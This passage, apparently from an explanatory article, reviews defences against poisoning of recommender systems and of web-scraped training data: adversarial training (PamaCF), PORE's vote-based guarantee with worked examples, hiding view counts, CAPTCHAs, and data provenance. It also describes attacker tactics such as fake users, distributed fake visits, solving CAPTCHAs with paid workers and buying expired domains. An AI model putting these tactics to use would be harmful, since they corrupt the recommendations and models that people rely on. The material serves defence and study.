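Here Θ stands for the lists of numbers that represent the users and items, and Δ is the small change to those lists that would do the most damage. The recommender must stay accurate even after that change, so a few fake users should find it harder to shift its predictions. The sharpness-aware attack used the same idea on the attacker's side.

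APR puts the same limit on the size of the change for everyone. PamaCF, which Zhang and colleagues developed, adjusts the limit for each user in proportion to

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the difference between the length of the user's list of numbers and the average length, divided by the average. A user of average length gets a c of 0.5, and one of twice that length gets about 0.73. A longer list can absorb a larger change before the recommender starts to misjudge what the person likes.

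On Gowalla, PamaCF cut the hit ratio by 47% to 90%, depending on the attack, and also improved recall. It reduced the hit ratio in every test on the two other datasets too. The lack of a trade-off is unusual for a defence. The researchers offer a theoretical explanation, but it covers only a much simplified recommender with a single item. The attackers in these tests had no access to the recommender's internal workings and didn't adapt to the defence. The results are promising, but they don't show what would happen if an attacker developed fake users on a substitute recommender with the same robust training.

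### A guarantee for part of the list

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts voting to recommenders and proves that some of a person's recommendations will survive a given number of fake users. It draws a random sample of users, trains a recommender on their ratings alone, and repeats this many times. In the standard setting, each recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample. The ten items with the most votes form the person's final list.

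The proof works by counting the possible samples of users. Adding fake users creates new possible samples, but every sample made up entirely of genuine users is still possible, and its vote doesn't change. The attacker therefore controls only the votes from samples that include a fake user.

Suppose an attacker adds ten fake users to the 6,040 in MovieLens 1M, an increase of 0.17%, and each sample contains 500 users. Among the samples that include Ben, about 137 then contain a fake user for every 100 that don't. To remove all ten of Ben's original recommendations, the attacker has to raise ten other films above the strongest of them. Suppose that for every 100 votes from samples without a fake user, the strongest original film has 20 and the ten other films have 30 between them. Even if the attacker's 137 votes all go to those ten films, they average only 16.7 votes each, so they can't all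 pass 20 and the original film stays on the list.

However, the number of votes the attacker controls grows very fast as fake users are added. By the same formula, 28 fake users, or 0.46%, give the attacker over 1,000 votes for every 100 clean ones. That is enough to lift ten films above one that received every clean vote, so at these settings the guarantee disappears before the share of fake users reaches 1%. Smaller samples help, because with 100 users per sample, 60 fake users would give the attacker only about 168 votes for every 100 clean ones. But each recommender would have less data to learn from.

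Without an attack, the voting system was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. On MovieLens 1M, voting changed the share of recommended films that people had rated in the held-out data from 27.0% to 26.3% with one type of recommender and from 32.4% to 36.3% with another. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 users per sample for this comparison, which weakens the guarantee, but they report similar accuracy with other sample sizes. The larger drawback is the amount of computation, because the standard setting requires 100,000 recommenders. For a dataset of ten million ratings, they used only 1,000 recommenders.

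PORE doesn't protect against promotion of a chosen item. If it guarantees nine of a person's ten recommendations, an attacker can still put the target item in the remaining slot. Doing this for every user would give a hit ratio of 100% without violating the guarantee. Jia and colleagues leave to future work the problem of limiting how many people see a target item. They also assume that fake users can rate every item in the catalogue, which few real people do. A site that capped the number of ratings per account could probably offer a stronger guarantee, but the cap would restrict its most active customers.

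### Less information and fewer fake visits

Exact view counts help attackers plan more effective fake co-visitation attacks, so Yang and Gong suggested that sites show only a range. In their simulations, ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, roughly as much as hiding the counts altogether.

The simulated attacker picked a random number from each range. A more careful attacker could estimate popularity from comments, sales or reviews, or test an anchor, so the defence might help less in practice. Genuine viewers would lose some information, but a person choosing a video rarely needs to know whether it has 4,200 views or 5,100.

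Yang and Gong also suggested showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, to visitors who make too many requests from one internet address. None of the sites they attacked did this. A low request limit would annoy genuine visitors. Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles, or use software that often succeeds. They can also spread their visits over many addresses, as Yang and Gong did with a service that cost about 10 dollars a month and offered more than 100 servers around the world.

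Yang and Gong thought sites could give registered users more weight and limit how much each account can contribute to the link between any two items. An attacker would then need many accounts instead of one program making many visits. A site could also look for an obscure item that suddenly shares many visits with others, although the same thing happens when a genuine video becomes popular overnight. Yang and Gong couldn't test how well this would work because they had no access to a site's records.

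### Controlling where data comes from

Data provenance means recording where each training example came from and whether it has changed. The digital fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues recommended for web datasets are a simple form of it, and they stop attackers who buy expired domains. But ordinary fingerprints also reject pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed, and they miss any poison already present when the dataset's publisher recorded the fingerprints.

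A developer who records the source of each training example could also limit how many come from any one website, so that an attacker would have to control several. If a site turned out to be malicious, the developer could delete all of its examples. Using only well-known publishers would be safer still, but it would exclude many subjects and languages that mostly appear on small websites. Models trained on the remaining data would probably work less well for the people who use those sites.

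Recommenders can't be as selective, because they need to learn from everyone's behaviour. A platform can require a verified phone number or ignore activity from accounts less than a month old, which makes fake users more expensive. These rules also make recommendations worse for new customers and slower to include a new seller whose first buyers have only just joined. They are much less effective against attackers who take over established accounts, as many of those behind Turkey's fake Twitter trends did.
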